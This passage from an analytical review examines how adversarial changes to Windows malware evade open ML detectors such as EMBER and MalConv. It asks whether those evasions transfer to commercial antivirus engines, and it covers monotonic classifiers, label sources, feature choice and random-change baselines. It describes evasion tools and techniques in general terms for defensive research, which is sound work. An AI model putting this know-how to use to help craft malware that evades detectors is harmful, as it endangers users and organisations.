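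When the attacker saw only scores and had 3,000 queries per file, the order reversed and the proprietary copies held up better. The paper suggests that a large training set makes a network less sensitive to random changes, which a query attack has to start with. For attacks that use gradients, it suggests that more data produces a more complicated boundary between harmless and malicious files, with more places to cross it. It doesn't test either explanation directly.

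The exact comparison deserves limited weight because it used only 104 malicious files, 37 of which are in EMBER, and because its thresholds were set to allow 0.1% false positives on EMBER's test set. A vendor would set the threshold on its own files. At the study's thresholds, the EMBER copies detected 93% to 95% of the malware in EMBER's test set, while the proprietary copies detected only 49% to 50%. The study measures the share of altered files that a model still detects, so a copy that detects less from the start can look less robust than it is.

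### Open datasets tested on one another

Most researchers have no proprietary data, but they can train on one open dataset and test on another. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, using six datasets in EMBER's version 2 feature format. They trained one group of models on EMBER's 2018 edition and BODMAS, which has about 134,000 files from 2019 and 2020. For a second group they added ERMDS, which has about 106,000 files, including many programs with deliberately disguised (obfuscated) code or packaging.

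Each group included four kinds of tree-based model. The table gives results for LightGBM with the 384 most useful features. Of the four kinds, LightGBM did best on the groups' own test files. TRITIUM contains files collected in 2022, and INFERNO contains malware made with the tools of attackers hired to test a company's defences.

| Test set | Trained without ERMDS: detection at 1% / 0.1% false positives | Trained with ERMDS: detection at 1% / 0.1% false positives |
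|---|---|---|
| The group's own test files | 97.50% / 91.25% | 96.90% / 89.61% |
| TRITIUM | 96.28% / 81.10% | 95.96% / 77.54% |
| INFERNO | 86.47% / 81.91% | 86.18% / 45.15% |
| SOREL-20M | 35.46% / 14.78% | 6.04% / 0.19% |
| ERMDS | 9.36% / 2.97% | no separate result |

Adding obfuscated files to the training data clearly hurt performance on SOREL-20M. It probably helped on obfuscated files, but this has to be inferred because Vieira and colleagues give no separate ERMDS score for the second group. That group's own test files included some from ERMDS. If the test files had the same mix as the datasets, the model must have detected at least half of the obfuscated malware to reach 96.90% overall. The model trained without obfuscated files detected only 9.36% of it. The two tests used different harmless files and thresholds, but a gap this large probably reflects a real gain.

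The sharp drop in detection on SOREL-20M is harder to explain. Its files date from 2017 to 2019, so they are no newer than the training data. They aren't unusually difficult, since models trained on SOREL-20M detect over 90% of its malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The remaining explanations are differences in who collected and labelled the files, and perhaps in the parser version that produced the features. SOREL-20M is the closest in this group to a vendor's own collection, and a model with excellent results on open test files missed most of its malware. But a vendor would train on its own data and avoid much of this loss, so the result shows how much two collections can differ and provides little evidence of how a product would perform.

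When models were trained without ERMDS, the best one varied by dataset. LightGBM did best on TRITIUM, but Vieira and colleagues name a random forest as best on INFERNO and Extra Trees, a similar method, as best on SOREL-20M. On SOREL-20M, Extra Trees detected 54.64% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, well ahead of LightGBM. With ERMDS in the training data, XGBoost, a close relative of LightGBM, did best on all three datasets.

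Even on a single test set, which model did better depended on the false-positive threshold. On TRITIUM, the XGBoost model trained with ERMDS scored higher than LightGBM at 1% false positives (97.13% to 95.96%) but lower at 0.1% (65.89% to 77.54%). Some of the swings at 0.1% are probably noise. INFERNO has only 1,432 harmless files, so a single file can determine where that threshold falls, and LightGBM's drop from 81.91% to 45.15% may mean very little. SOREL-20M is large enough to avoid this problem.

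### Training data that ages

Elastic's *Beware Steep Decline* describes how Endgame, which published EMBER, studied the effect of the age of training data. Endgame trained nine versions of the benchmark model, one for each month from March to November 2017, on all files seen up to that point. It then tested each version on the files from each later month and measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one.

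No single version's performance declined steadily over time, perhaps because some months' files are easier than others. Endgame therefore fixed the test month and compared versions. On December's files, for example, performance fell as the gap between the training data and December grew. Later versions also had more training files, so Endgame repeated the experiment with training sets of equal size. The pattern was essentially the same, so the recent files helped because of their age and not just their number.

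Endgame, which owned both models, concluded that it could use EMBER's decline to decide how often to retrain MalwareScore, its production model. This direct inference from an open model to a commercial one is modest, since it requires only that both lose accuracy as new malware appears. Endgame did not publish the same measurements for MalwareScore, so outsiders can't tell whether the two decline at the same speed. AUC also averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a sharp fall in detection at the low false-positive rates that products need.

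Many published tests hide this decline because researchers split the dataset at random, so the model trains on some files that are newer than its test files. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and training on one member may be enough to catch the rest, but in real use a new family has no earlier members to learn from. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined this problem with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

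The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with the detection rate. When apps were split at random into training and test sets, the DREBIN classifier had an F1 score of 0.91, and MaMaDroid, which looks at how an app's functions call one another, had a score of 0.83. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid scored 0.32.

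An unrealistically high share of malware in the test set also inflates F1. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless files. If 100 of 1,000 files are malicious, it makes 80 correct detections and 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector makes 720 correct detections and 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.96 even when the test files were newer than the training files. Detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate don't depend on the share of malware, which is another reason to prefer them.

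Correcting the splits also changed the ranking. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by the best scores in the original papers, but it came last in the realistic test, behind DREBIN and a neural network that used DREBIN's features. Over two years, the network led DREBIN by 0.64 to 0.58 on a version of F1 averaged over time. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) followed the two for four years in an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps. The network was ahead in the second year but had lost its lead by the third, and over all four years the two were level, at 0.49 for the network and 0.50 for DREBIN.

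Production models don't usually go four years without an update, though, and Pendlebury and colleagues also tested updated models. Each month, they labelled the 1% of new apps that DREBIN classified with the least confidence and added them to the training data, which raised its score over two years from 0.58 to 0.71. Retraining monthly on every new app raised it to 0.82. DREBIN stayed ahead of MaMaDroid throughout, so regular retraining can change scores a lot without changing the ranking. The decline in a frozen open model is a poor estimate of the decline in a product that its vendor updates every month. The Android figures may also overstate the problem for Windows, where Kan and colleagues found drift less pronounced.

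Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) argue in *EXE-Bench* that earlier rankings of Windows malware detectors aren't comparable, because each study used different data, splits and thresholds. They trained 30 detectors on the same files, then tested them on files collected five years later and on malware deliberately altered to evade detection. Most of the deep networks did well only right after training, while models with hand-made features generally performed well for longer and were more resistant to attacks. Because the training data was the same, the differences must come from the models. The study can't show whether the detectors would rank the same if trained on a vendor's data.

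### Labels from antivirus engines

Training data also includes labels, and open datasets take many of theirs from the commercial products that researchers want to study. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four engines detected it, whereas EMBER's first edition required more than 40. They treated apps with no detections as harmless and left out those with one to three, which made up roughly 13% of their source collection. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, also recommends a minimum of four detections.

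The number of VirusTotal engines that must flag an app changes which apps count as malware. According to *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), requiring only one or two engines can mislabel harmless apps, especially new ones, while requiring half of all engines can miss recent malware and ambiguous types such as adware. *Maat* (2020) points out that no fixed number stays reliable for long, because VirusTotal changes which engines it includes. The paper also warns that developers may trust a poor detector because it scores well against inaccurate labels.

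A model trained on such labels partly imitates commercial engines, because it learns to predict their collective verdict on a file, including their shared mistakes. If most engines miss a certain kind of malware, the dataset either omits it or labels it harmless, and the open model learns to miss it too. This could make some weaknesses transfer better than the differences in training data would suggest.

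This imitation is limited. An engine may have flagged a file because of a signature, a known hash or something the program did when it ran, and the open model must reproduce that verdict from other evidence. Two classifiers can agree on nearly every ordinary file and still respond differently when someone renames a section or adds bytes. The model also learns the engines' consensus, which may not closely match any single product. None of these labelling studies tested whether imitation makes files altered to evade the open model more likely to evade commercial products.

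Labels also affect the test files. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) notes that labels from antivirus products favour what those products already recognise, which makes evaluation easier than it should be. Test sets labelled this way tend to omit malware that evades most engines, which a tester would want to include when measuring robustness.

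Labels become more reliable with time, but vendors can't always wait. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped their collection at the end of 2016 partly because earlier research had found that VirusTotal's verdicts settle after about a year. A vendor that retrains every month needs labels for files that are only weeks old. The same earlier research estimated that analysts at an average company could label only about 80 files a day by hand. The rest need automatic labels, which may come partly from other companies' engines. A production model trained on these labels could inherit some of the same mistakes as an open one.

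## Experiments that change the features

Two vendors could train classifiers on the same files and labels but with different features, and the classifiers could have different weaknesses, because altering a file affects a classifier only through its features. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) tested how much the choice of features affects robustness. They trained several kinds of detector twice on the same files, once with EMBER's features and once with 40 hand-picked features.

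### The same detectors with different features

Gimenez and colleagues looked for features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to change. Some of the 40 features count things that are easy to add to a file but hard to remove automatically, such as sections and imported functions. Others detect signs of tampering, such as a missing signature or a change to the DOS stub, a short program near the start of a PE file that runs only on the old DOS operating system.

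Their malware came from 670 families, with 100 files from each. They trained on 120 families and tested on the other 550, so the test malware had no close relatives in the training data. The 16,611 harmless files came from default Windows installations and online software repositories. To measure robustness, they took 200 malicious files that a detector had caught and ran eight attacks on each, using the public toolkit secml-malware. These attacks keep the program working, rely only on the detector's output, and were limited to 60 seconds each. The table shows each detector's AUC on unaltered files and the share of the 200 files that it still detected under every attack.

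| Detector | EMBER features: AUC / resisted | Hand-picked features: AUC / resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 88.6% / 0% | 83.7% / 93.5% |
| Random forest | 96.2% / 81.0% | 94.6% / 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% / 75.0% | 92.3% / 99.0% |
| Neural network | 91.6% / 82.0% | 89.9% / 100% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% / 73.5% | 76.2% / 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | 87.4% / 71.5% | 69.0% / 100% |

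A nearest-neighbour detector labels a file based on the training files with the most similar features. The attacks got all 200 files past it when it used EMBER's features, but only 13 when it used the hand-picked features. The training files, the type of model and the attacks were the same, so the difference comes from the features. For the random forest, switching from EMBER's features to the hand-picked ones reduced the number of evading files from 38 to 3.

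The hand-picked features lowered the forest's AUC by 1.6 points and that of the boosted trees, the type of model in EMBER's benchmark, by 5.2 points. The loss could be larger at the low false-positive rates that products need. Gimenez and colleagues don't report detection at those rates, and they don't report setting the detectors to a common false-positive rate before attacking them. The 98.5% applies to eight attacks with a minute each, and some of the features were designed to detect the kind of tampering these attacks do. An attacker who can edit the malware's source code has many more options.

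Gimenez and colleagues also found a way to choose robust features without an expert. They compared 1,033 altered files with their originals and dropped every EMBER feature whose value any alteration had lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features resisted every attack, with an AUC of 95.2%, only one point lower than before. Training on altered files while keeping all the features gave an AUC of 97.6% and stopped about 95% of attacks. A vendor could therefore start from EMBER's published feature list, remove the fragile features, and get a much more robust model than the benchmark. Outsiders who knew only that the product used "EMBER-like" features couldn't tell that the vendor had removed any.

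### Monotonic classifiers

The last two detectors in the table are monotonic, meaning that raising a feature can never lower the malware score. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed this as a defence against evasion. If every feature of a file x′ is at least as high as the same feature of a file x, a monotonic classifier f must satisfy

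f(x) ≤ f(x′)

An attacker who can only increase feature values can't get a detected file past such a classifier, even with full knowledge of the model and unlimited changes.

Suppose an ordinary classifier adds 1.5 points if a file uses a packer (a tool that compresses or encrypts a program's contents until it runs) and 1 point if it imports a networking library. It subtracts 1.2 points if the file contains text from a well-known game, and it flags any file that scores at least 2. A packed malicious program that uses the network scores 2.5. If its author adds the game's text, the score drops to 1.3 and the classifier doesn't flag the file. A monotonic classifier can't have the negative weight, so the score stays at 2.5.

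The example also shows why monotonic classifiers are less accurate. If the real game is packed and uses the network, the ordinary classifier scores it 1.3 and correctly lets it through. If the negative weight is removed and the others stay the same, the game scores 2.5, the same as the malware. The vendor must then either accept the false alarm or raise the threshold and let both files through.

The guarantee holds for real files only if attackers can raise the features but not lower them. Incer and colleagues started with about 200,000 yes-or-no features from VirusTotal reports. Many record what a program did when VirusTotal ran it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as header metadata and the network addresses a program contacts, which left about 100,000.

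Incer and colleagues also rewrote some features to make them fit. Attackers can easily switch packers, which turns one packer's feature off and another's on, so the researchers merged these into a single feature that shows whether a file uses any packer. They also reversed the signature features, so that each is 1 when a particular trusted company has *not* signed the file. Removing a signature then raises the feature, and lowering it would require that company's signature, which malware authors can't normally get.

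The guarantee still doesn't cover some attacks. Malware authors may find another way to do what a suspicious import or file operation did. Incer and colleagues concede that this is probably possible but expect it to take a lot of effort. Someone who steals a trusted company's signing key can lower a signature feature. Malware can also check whether it is running in a sandbox and stay inactive, so that the suspicious operations never appear in the report. The defence isn't designed to stop attackers who tamper with the training data. Incer and colleagues didn't test the classifier against attacks, so the claim of robustness depends on their judgement about which features are hard to lower.

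Gimenez and colleagues show what happens when this condition fails. EMBER records the proportion of each byte value in a file, so adding bytes of one value lowers the proportions of all the others. If a value makes up 30% of a file and the attacker doubles the file's length with other values, that value's share drops to 15%. The monotonic constraint can't prevent a score from falling when the features fall. In the table, the monotonic models with EMBER's features were no more robust than the ordinary ones. No attack succeeded against the monotonic models with the hand-picked features, which additions can't lower.

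Gimenez and colleagues designed a neural network, ERDALT, to learn new features that an attacker's changes don't affect. For example, an attacker might replace calls to one Windows function with calls to a close equivalent, which lowers one count and raises the other. The network can learn to add the two counts, because their sum stays the same. With EMBER's features, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted attacks on 96.0% of files. However, it has to learn from examples of attacks, and the proof that it is robust holds only if those examples cover every effect that an attacker's changes can have on the original features.

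Incer and colleagues measured the loss in detection at five dates between 2013 and 2014, each time training on 500,000 earlier scans and testing on the next 40,000. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier that used all the features. This loss of about 13 points comes from both dropping features and imposing the constraint. In Gimenez and colleagues' experiment, the constraint alone lowered the AUC of boosted trees by 4.8 points with EMBER's features and 16.1 points with the hand-picked ones.

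Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either did. One such combination detected 73% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. The monotonic classifier detected 56% on its own, so the guarantee covered those files. An attacker could alter the other 17% to evade detection. The guarantee doesn't cover new malware either. The monotonic classifier trained in March 2013 detected 57% of malware at first but only 44% in June 2014, while its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

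### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft reported in 2019 that Incer and colleagues' paper had inspired it to add monotonic models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018. The first were logistic regressions, which use a weighted sum of features, as in the example above. By the time of the report, Microsoft was using three monotonic classifiers. Another Microsoft description of Defender lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among the product's components.

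Microsoft reports, consistent with the research, that its monotonic models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both. The monotonic models help with malware that looks harmless because of added content. For example, attackers sometimes impersonate a legitimate company to get a code-signing certificate, and the LockerGoga ransomware carried such a signature. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates completely, which is stricter than Incer and colleagues' approach of trusting a checked list of companies.

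According to Microsoft, one of its monotonic models protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. This is evidence that the defence is useful in a product, but it isn't an evasion rate. Microsoft doesn't say how many attacks the model missed, how many false alarms it raised, or how much of the blocked malware attackers had altered to evade detection.

It also isn't clear that the guarantee extends to Defender as a whole. Microsoft uses a stacked ensemble, which feeds the classifiers' outputs into another model. If that model treats a low score from a non-monotonic classifier as evidence that a file is harmless, adding harmless content could change the final verdict. Incer and colleagues avoid this problem because a detection by their monotonic classifier is always enough to flag the file. Microsoft doesn't disclose whether its combining model is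 also monotonic, or whether added content can lower any of the features.

The same approach can apply to a program's behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes models that read a log of what a program does. Each new line in the log can raise but not lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so malware can't hide harmful actions among harmless ones.

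### Altered files tested on detectors with other features

Features also affect whether adversarial examples transfer between detectors. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) altered files to evade one detector and then tested them on two others. The first detector, MalConv, reads raw bytes. The second was a random forest that used four of EMBER's feature groups: byte counts, byte entropy, strings and sections. The third used ssdeep, a fuzzy hash that divides a file into pieces and hashes each separately, so that similar files have similar hashes.

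To evade MalConv and the forest, Salman and colleagues moved blocks of each file's code to a new section and filled the gaps with instructions that have no effect. For MalConv, they used its gradient to choose the filler. To evade ssdeep, they replaced instructions throughout the file with equivalents of the same length, for example adding −4 instead of subtracting 4. The table shows the share of malicious files that each detector caught before and after the changes.

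| Files altered to evade | Detected by MalConv | Detected by EMBER-feature forest | Detected by ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (2,765 files) | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| EMBER-feature forest (1,148 files) | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep (1,889 files) | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

The attack on MalConv reduced MalConv's detections by 52%, but the forest's by only 4% and ssdeep's by 3%. These are net figures for all the altered files, including those that failed to evade MalConv. Even if all 90 detections that the forest lost were among the roughly 1,160 that MalConv lost, the transfer rate would be only about 8%.

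Salman and colleagues attribute this to the different features, and the details of the attack support that explanation. A small amount of well-chosen filler can change MalConv's classification but barely changes the forest's byte counts, which cover large parts of the file. Most of ssdeep's pieces also remain intact, since most of these files differed from their originals by less than 10%. The attack on ssdeep changed much more of each file, and the forest lost 12% of its detections. Different features therefore reduced transfer but didn't always prevent it.

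However, the experiment didn't isolate the effect of features, because the detectors also differed in design and training data. Shared features don't guarantee transfer. In the 2018 experiment, almost no altered files transferred between two copies of MalConv trained on different data. Salman and colleagues cite that experiment to support their explanation, although both models had the same kind of input. But they also report that Hu, Wang and colleagues got altered malware past several types of model that all used the same features (*Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning-based Malware Detection*, 2022).

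Some results in the table are also weaker tests than they appear. The ssdeep detector started at 100% because its database already contained the original files, so it was recognising altered copies of known malware. In the attack on the forest, Salman and colleagues could process only 34% of the malware, and the forest lost just 23% of its detections. MalConv's counts in the same row are identical before and after the changes, yet Salman and colleagues report that its detection rate rose from 76% to 89% on 606 of the same files. Both could be true only if MalConv's losses on the remaining files exactly cancelled out that gain.

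Salman and colleagues also tried combining the three detectors by majority vote. On those 606 files, the vote caught 94% of the originals and 95% of the files altered to evade the forest, but only 76% of the files altered to evade MalConv and 54% of those altered to evade ssdeep. When ssdeep missed a file, both of the other detectors had to flag it, and each missed many files on its own. Combining different features works better if each detector is accurate by itself.

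Vendors also combine features in their products. Microsoft says that some of Defender's machine learning models train only on fuzzy hashes. Holly Stewart, who led research on the product, calls diversity of models "key" to resisting tampering. If a file evades an open model that reads bytes, a commercial product may therefore still check it with several detectors that use other features.

### Features that stand in for malice

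Classifiers can rely on features that have little to do with whether a file is malicious, such as the font objects in PDF documents. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) used a tool called TRUSTEE to look for such features. TRUSTEE trains a small decision tree to imitate a classifier and ranks the features the tree uses. Mohammed and Zhang then checked by hand where the top features came from.

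Their main dataset had 33,681 packed malicious files, 12,647 packed harmless files, 4,396 unpacked harmless files and no unpacked malware. They built six training mixes, each half packed malware and half harmless files. The packed share of the harmless files ranged from none to all across the mixes. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, five times on each mix.

When all the harmless files were unpacked, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text "QQSV", which is how four common machine instructions look when read as letters. It appears in code from Microsoft's compiler. Because packing hides the code, the text was in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones, and the network had learned to use it to recognise unpacked programs.

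Adding packed harmless files made this clue less useful, and the network switched to short byte sequences from digital certificates. These remained among the top features even when every file was packed, because the harmless files were more often signed. Across the experiments, Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85% to 90% of the top features were unrelated to malicious behaviour.

They repeated the experiments with XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, and report similar results. But the importance scores they print for XGBoost on the first mix match TabNet's to three decimal places in all five runs, which suggests a copying error. On the other mixes, XGBoost's scores differ from TabNet's and are again higher for certificate sequences.

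On EMBER, one feature had nearly all the importance in two of three runs, and two features shared it in the third. The dominant feature changed each time, from a measure of byte entropy to an import to the number of web addresses in the file. Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the model relies on a single strong feature. They don't report how well TRUSTEE's small tree, which the importance scores describe, reproduced the EMBER model's verdicts. If several features carry similar information, the tree could also pick a different one each time. The evidence for this kind of reliance is stronger on the first dataset than on EMBER.

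A feature can also be unrelated to behaviour and still be hard for an attacker to exploit. Packing was the second most frequently used feature in one of Incer and colleagues' monotonic classifiers, after a Symantec reputation score. Malware authors who rely on packing to hide their code can't easily give it up, so the feature may be robust even though it causes false alarms on harmless packed programs.

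The way a pipeline extracts features from certificates affects how easily an attacker can fake them. If a feature records that a particular trusted company signed the file, an attacker needs that company's signature. If it records only that certain certificate bytes are present, an attacker can paste them in without a valid signature. Both features would look equally useful on ordinary files.

### Whether a production model would inherit the reliance

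A production model trained on similar files could learn the same shortcuts. Mohammed and Zhang say that packed malware far outnumbers packed harmless software in real-world datasets. A vendor that trains for accuracy on such data would probably get a model that treats packing as evidence of malware. But their experiments show that the shortcut a model relies on most changes with the mix of files. A vendor whose customers run a lot of packed commercial software might get a model that relies more on certificates. A commercial model could therefore share the open model's general weakness of relying on shortcuts, even if it relied on a different one.

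Vendors can also reduce the problem by checking signatures properly, adding reputation data, or removing features that cause too many false alarms. Researchers can't tell from an open model which of these a vendor has done, but they can use it to help decide what to test.

TRUSTEE needs the classifier's verdicts and its training data, so an outsider can't repeat Mohammed and Zhang's analysis on a product. A tester who has only the product's verdicts can change one property of a file at a time and compare the verdicts with those on the originals. For example, they could pack harmless programs, or add certificate bytes to malware without signing it. The test would need many files, along with control changes of similar size, because any change also gives the file a new hash and may affect its reputation.

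To tell whether the classifier or another component changed the verdict, the tester would need the classifier's own score with the other components turned off. The score would also show changes too small to alter the verdict. Researchers with access to scores from a model sold by Cylance found that it relied heavily on certain strings. To learn whether the training data caused this reliance, they would also have to retrain the model on a different mix of files, which normally only the vendor can do.

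## Files altered against open models and scanned by commercial engines

Researchers who can't see inside a commercial product can still scan files with it. To test whether adversarial examples transfer, they most commonly alter malicious files until an open model stops flagging them, then submit the files to VirusTotal and count how many engines still detect them. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) did this with six attacks and tens of thousands of files.

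### EMBER and the leading engines

Košťál and Jureček's first collection held 44,607 malicious Windows files, sorted by malware family. The EMBER model from 2018 detected 18,750 of them. They ran five existing attack tools, one of them in two versions. The tools edit headers, add unused content or compress the program, and look for changes that make a target model miss the file. For each original, the researchers kept the version with the lowest EMBER score, preferring versions no more than 1.5 times the original size. This got 18,441 of the 18,750 files, or 98.4%, past EMBER. On a second collection, sorted by malware type, the figure was 92.2%.

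VirusTotal had 70 engines at the time. Košťál and Jureček also looked separately at ten that the testing institute AV-TEST had recently rated as top products. Most of the ten resisted well, though a few were weaker. Some of the 70 missed many altered files from most of the tools. The paper shows these results only in charts and doesn't name the engines, so readers can't calculate the exact gap between EMBER and the engines or check which of the resistant products rely on machine learning.

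Files made to evade EMBER were generally less successful at evading the engines than files made to evade other models. Three of the attacks targeted EMBER, and the others targeted MalConv, EMBER2024 (a newer model) or an older decision-tree model. An attack that can query EMBER without limit may well find quirks that no other detector has. However, the tools also change files in different ways. GAMMA Sections, which targeted MalConv, increased the size of the type-labelled files by more than 1,000% on average, and a change that large could affect engines whichever model was targeted. Comparing the two versions of MalwareTotal, one targeting EMBER and the other EMBER2024, would best isolate the effect of the target, but the paper gives no figures for the difference.

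Košťál and Jureček didn't run the altered files to check whether they still worked. This matters most for Pesidious, the tool that produced 47.5% of the final family-labelled dataset and did well against the engines. Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, had tested Pesidious's changes one at a time on 100 harmless programs. Only 42 still behaved normally after it added an imported function, and 85 did after it added a section. Some products run suspicious files in a simulated computer and could reasonably leave a crashing program unflagged. Some of the apparent evasions may therefore be broken files.

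The 98.4% also describes a weak model. EMBER detected only 42.1% of the family-labelled originals, while EMBER2024 detected 97.6% and the tools seldom evaded it. Part of EMBER's low rate could come from the threshold of 0.871, which Košťál and Jureček took from the 2017 model and didn't recheck for the 2018 one. They also don't report how many harmless files EMBER2024 flagged at the threshold they used for it. Still, whether these attacks appear to work nearly always or seldom depends on which of the two models is tested.

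Košťál and Jureček also trained two new classifiers with EMBER's features and model type, each on the data that came with one of their source collections. EMBER missed 92.5% of the altered family-labelled files, while the new classifier for that collection missed 26.1%. On the type-labelled files, EMBER missed 93.5% and the new classifier 72.9%. Both new classifiers detected at least 97% of ordinary test malware, so the alterations caused nearly all of their misses. The new classifiers may have trained on the originals of some altered files, which would make the altered copies easier to recognise. Even so, a classifier with EMBER's features and model type did not necessarily miss the same files.

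### Targeted changes and random ones

An altered file can lose detections for reasons that have nothing to do with the open model. Its new hash gets it past lists of known files, and the change may have broken up a byte pattern that a signature looks for, or stopped the program from working. To allow for this, a tester needs a second set of the same files with random changes of the same kinds and size. The random changes cause all these side effects too, so the tester can subtract them:

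loss due to the open model ≈ loss after targeted changes − loss after random changes

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first tests of this kind in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent, a program that learns by trial and error, to choose up to ten changes per file. Its target was a decision-tree model that Endgame had trained on 100,000 files. They then scanned 200 files from each of four datasets with 65 engines on VirusTotal, comparing the agent's choices with a baseline of random ones.

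| Dataset | Evaded the open model: agent / random | Median engines detecting, agent | Median engines detecting, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% / 23% | 54 → 26 | 54 → 16 |
| Ransomware | 12% / 9% | 52.5 → 16.5 | 44.5 → 9.5 |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% / 9% | 57 → 25 | 56.5 → 20 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% / 18% | 49 → 18 | 49 → 21 |

Random changes ended with fewer detections than the agent's changes on three of the four datasets, and were clearly better on two of them. The comparison on the third, ransomware, is unclear because the two sets of original files started from different medians and lost about the same number of detections (36 for the agent and 35 for random changes). The agent was slightly better on the fourth dataset, adware. The large falls in detections are therefore poor evidence that what the agent learned from the open model transferred to the commercial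 engines. The agent had also learned little, since it beat random choice by at most three percentage points against that model.

Packing was the most common successful change against the open model on three of the datasets. It also hides byte patterns from signatures, which could explain why the engines lost so many detections. Broken files are another possible reason. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evading files, two didn't work properly. Kozák and colleagues later tested the public version of the tool on 100 harmless programs, and only four still worked as before after it added a section.

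*Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) reports a different result for the attack that Košťál and Jureček later used as GAMMA Sections. The attack adds sections filled with data from harmless programs. An optimiser modelled on natural selection tries many mixtures and keeps those that lower the target's score without adding too much to the file. Demetrio and colleagues used the attack to alter 200 malicious files against EMBER's decision trees, then scanned them with 70 engines. On average, 46.6 engines detected an original file, 40.8 detected it after 50 kilobytes of random data were added, and 34.5 detected it after the attack.

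The attack reduced detections by an average of about 12 per file, and random data alone would have removed nearly six of those. The size of the drop varied widely between products. The table shows how many percentage points the detection rate for the 200 files fell for each of nine well-known products, calculated from the rates in the paper's 2020 preprint. The last column is the drop from the attack minus the drop from random data.

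| Product | Lost to the attack on EMBER | Lost to random data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 63.0 | 8.0 | 55.0 |
| AV9 | 50.5 | 12.5 | 38.0 |
| AV4 | 21.0 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| AV6 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| AV8 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| AV2 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| AV5 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| AV3 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 2.5 |
| AV7 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 2.0 |

AV3 lost 41.5 points to the attack, but it lost 39 to random data, so its weakness has little to do with EMBER. AV1 lost 63 points to the attack and only 8 to random data, so it probably shares a weakness with EMBER. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that such products use machine learning on the file's static content as a first line of defence. Without the random-data results, the attack would seem to have transferred to both AV1 and AV3.

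The baseline adds only 50 kilobytes of random data, though, whereas the attack can add hundreds of kilobytes taken from real harmless programs. A better control would have added the same amount of harmless content without using EMBER to choose it. Demetrio and colleagues note that adding enough harmless content usually gets a file past their open models even when the optimiser receives only verdicts. AV1 and AV9 may therefore have a general weakness to harmless content, which would be weakness transfer, and using EMBER to choose the content may have made little difference.

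Kozák and colleagues found almost no transfer. They built AMG, an attack tool whose changes they had checked for damage, and trained an agent to use it against EMBER's decision trees. They then tried the altered files on MalConv and, through VirusTotal, on eight leading engines. For comparison, they ran AMG with randomly chosen changes and tested files from *MAB-Malware* (2020), another trained attack. The table shows evasion rates.

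| Files altered by | EMBER (the target) | MalConv | Eight engines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMG, trained agent | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% |
| AMG, random changes | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% |
| MAB-Malware | 76.12% | 60.1% | 2.61% |

The trained agent beat random changes by 17 percentage points against EMBER, but random changes did better against all eight commercial engines, and about five times as well on average. Random changes evaded one engine 34.48% of the time, which raises their average, but they still averaged 8.4% across the other seven.

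Kozák and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The agent may have learned to use only the few changes that affect EMBER, while random choice may have spread changes across the file and altered more of what the engines check. Broken files may also have contributed. AMG broke fewer files than the older tools, but only 66 of 100 programs still worked normally after it added an imported function, and random choice may have used that change more often.

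In the MAB-Malware row, 60.1% of the files prepared against EMBER also evaded MalConv, even though MalConv has a different design and takes different input. The same attack evaded the commercial engines only 2.61% of the time, so a researcher with only open models would have overestimated how well it transfers. Endgame trained both open models on the EMBER dataset, so they have training data in common that the engines lack.

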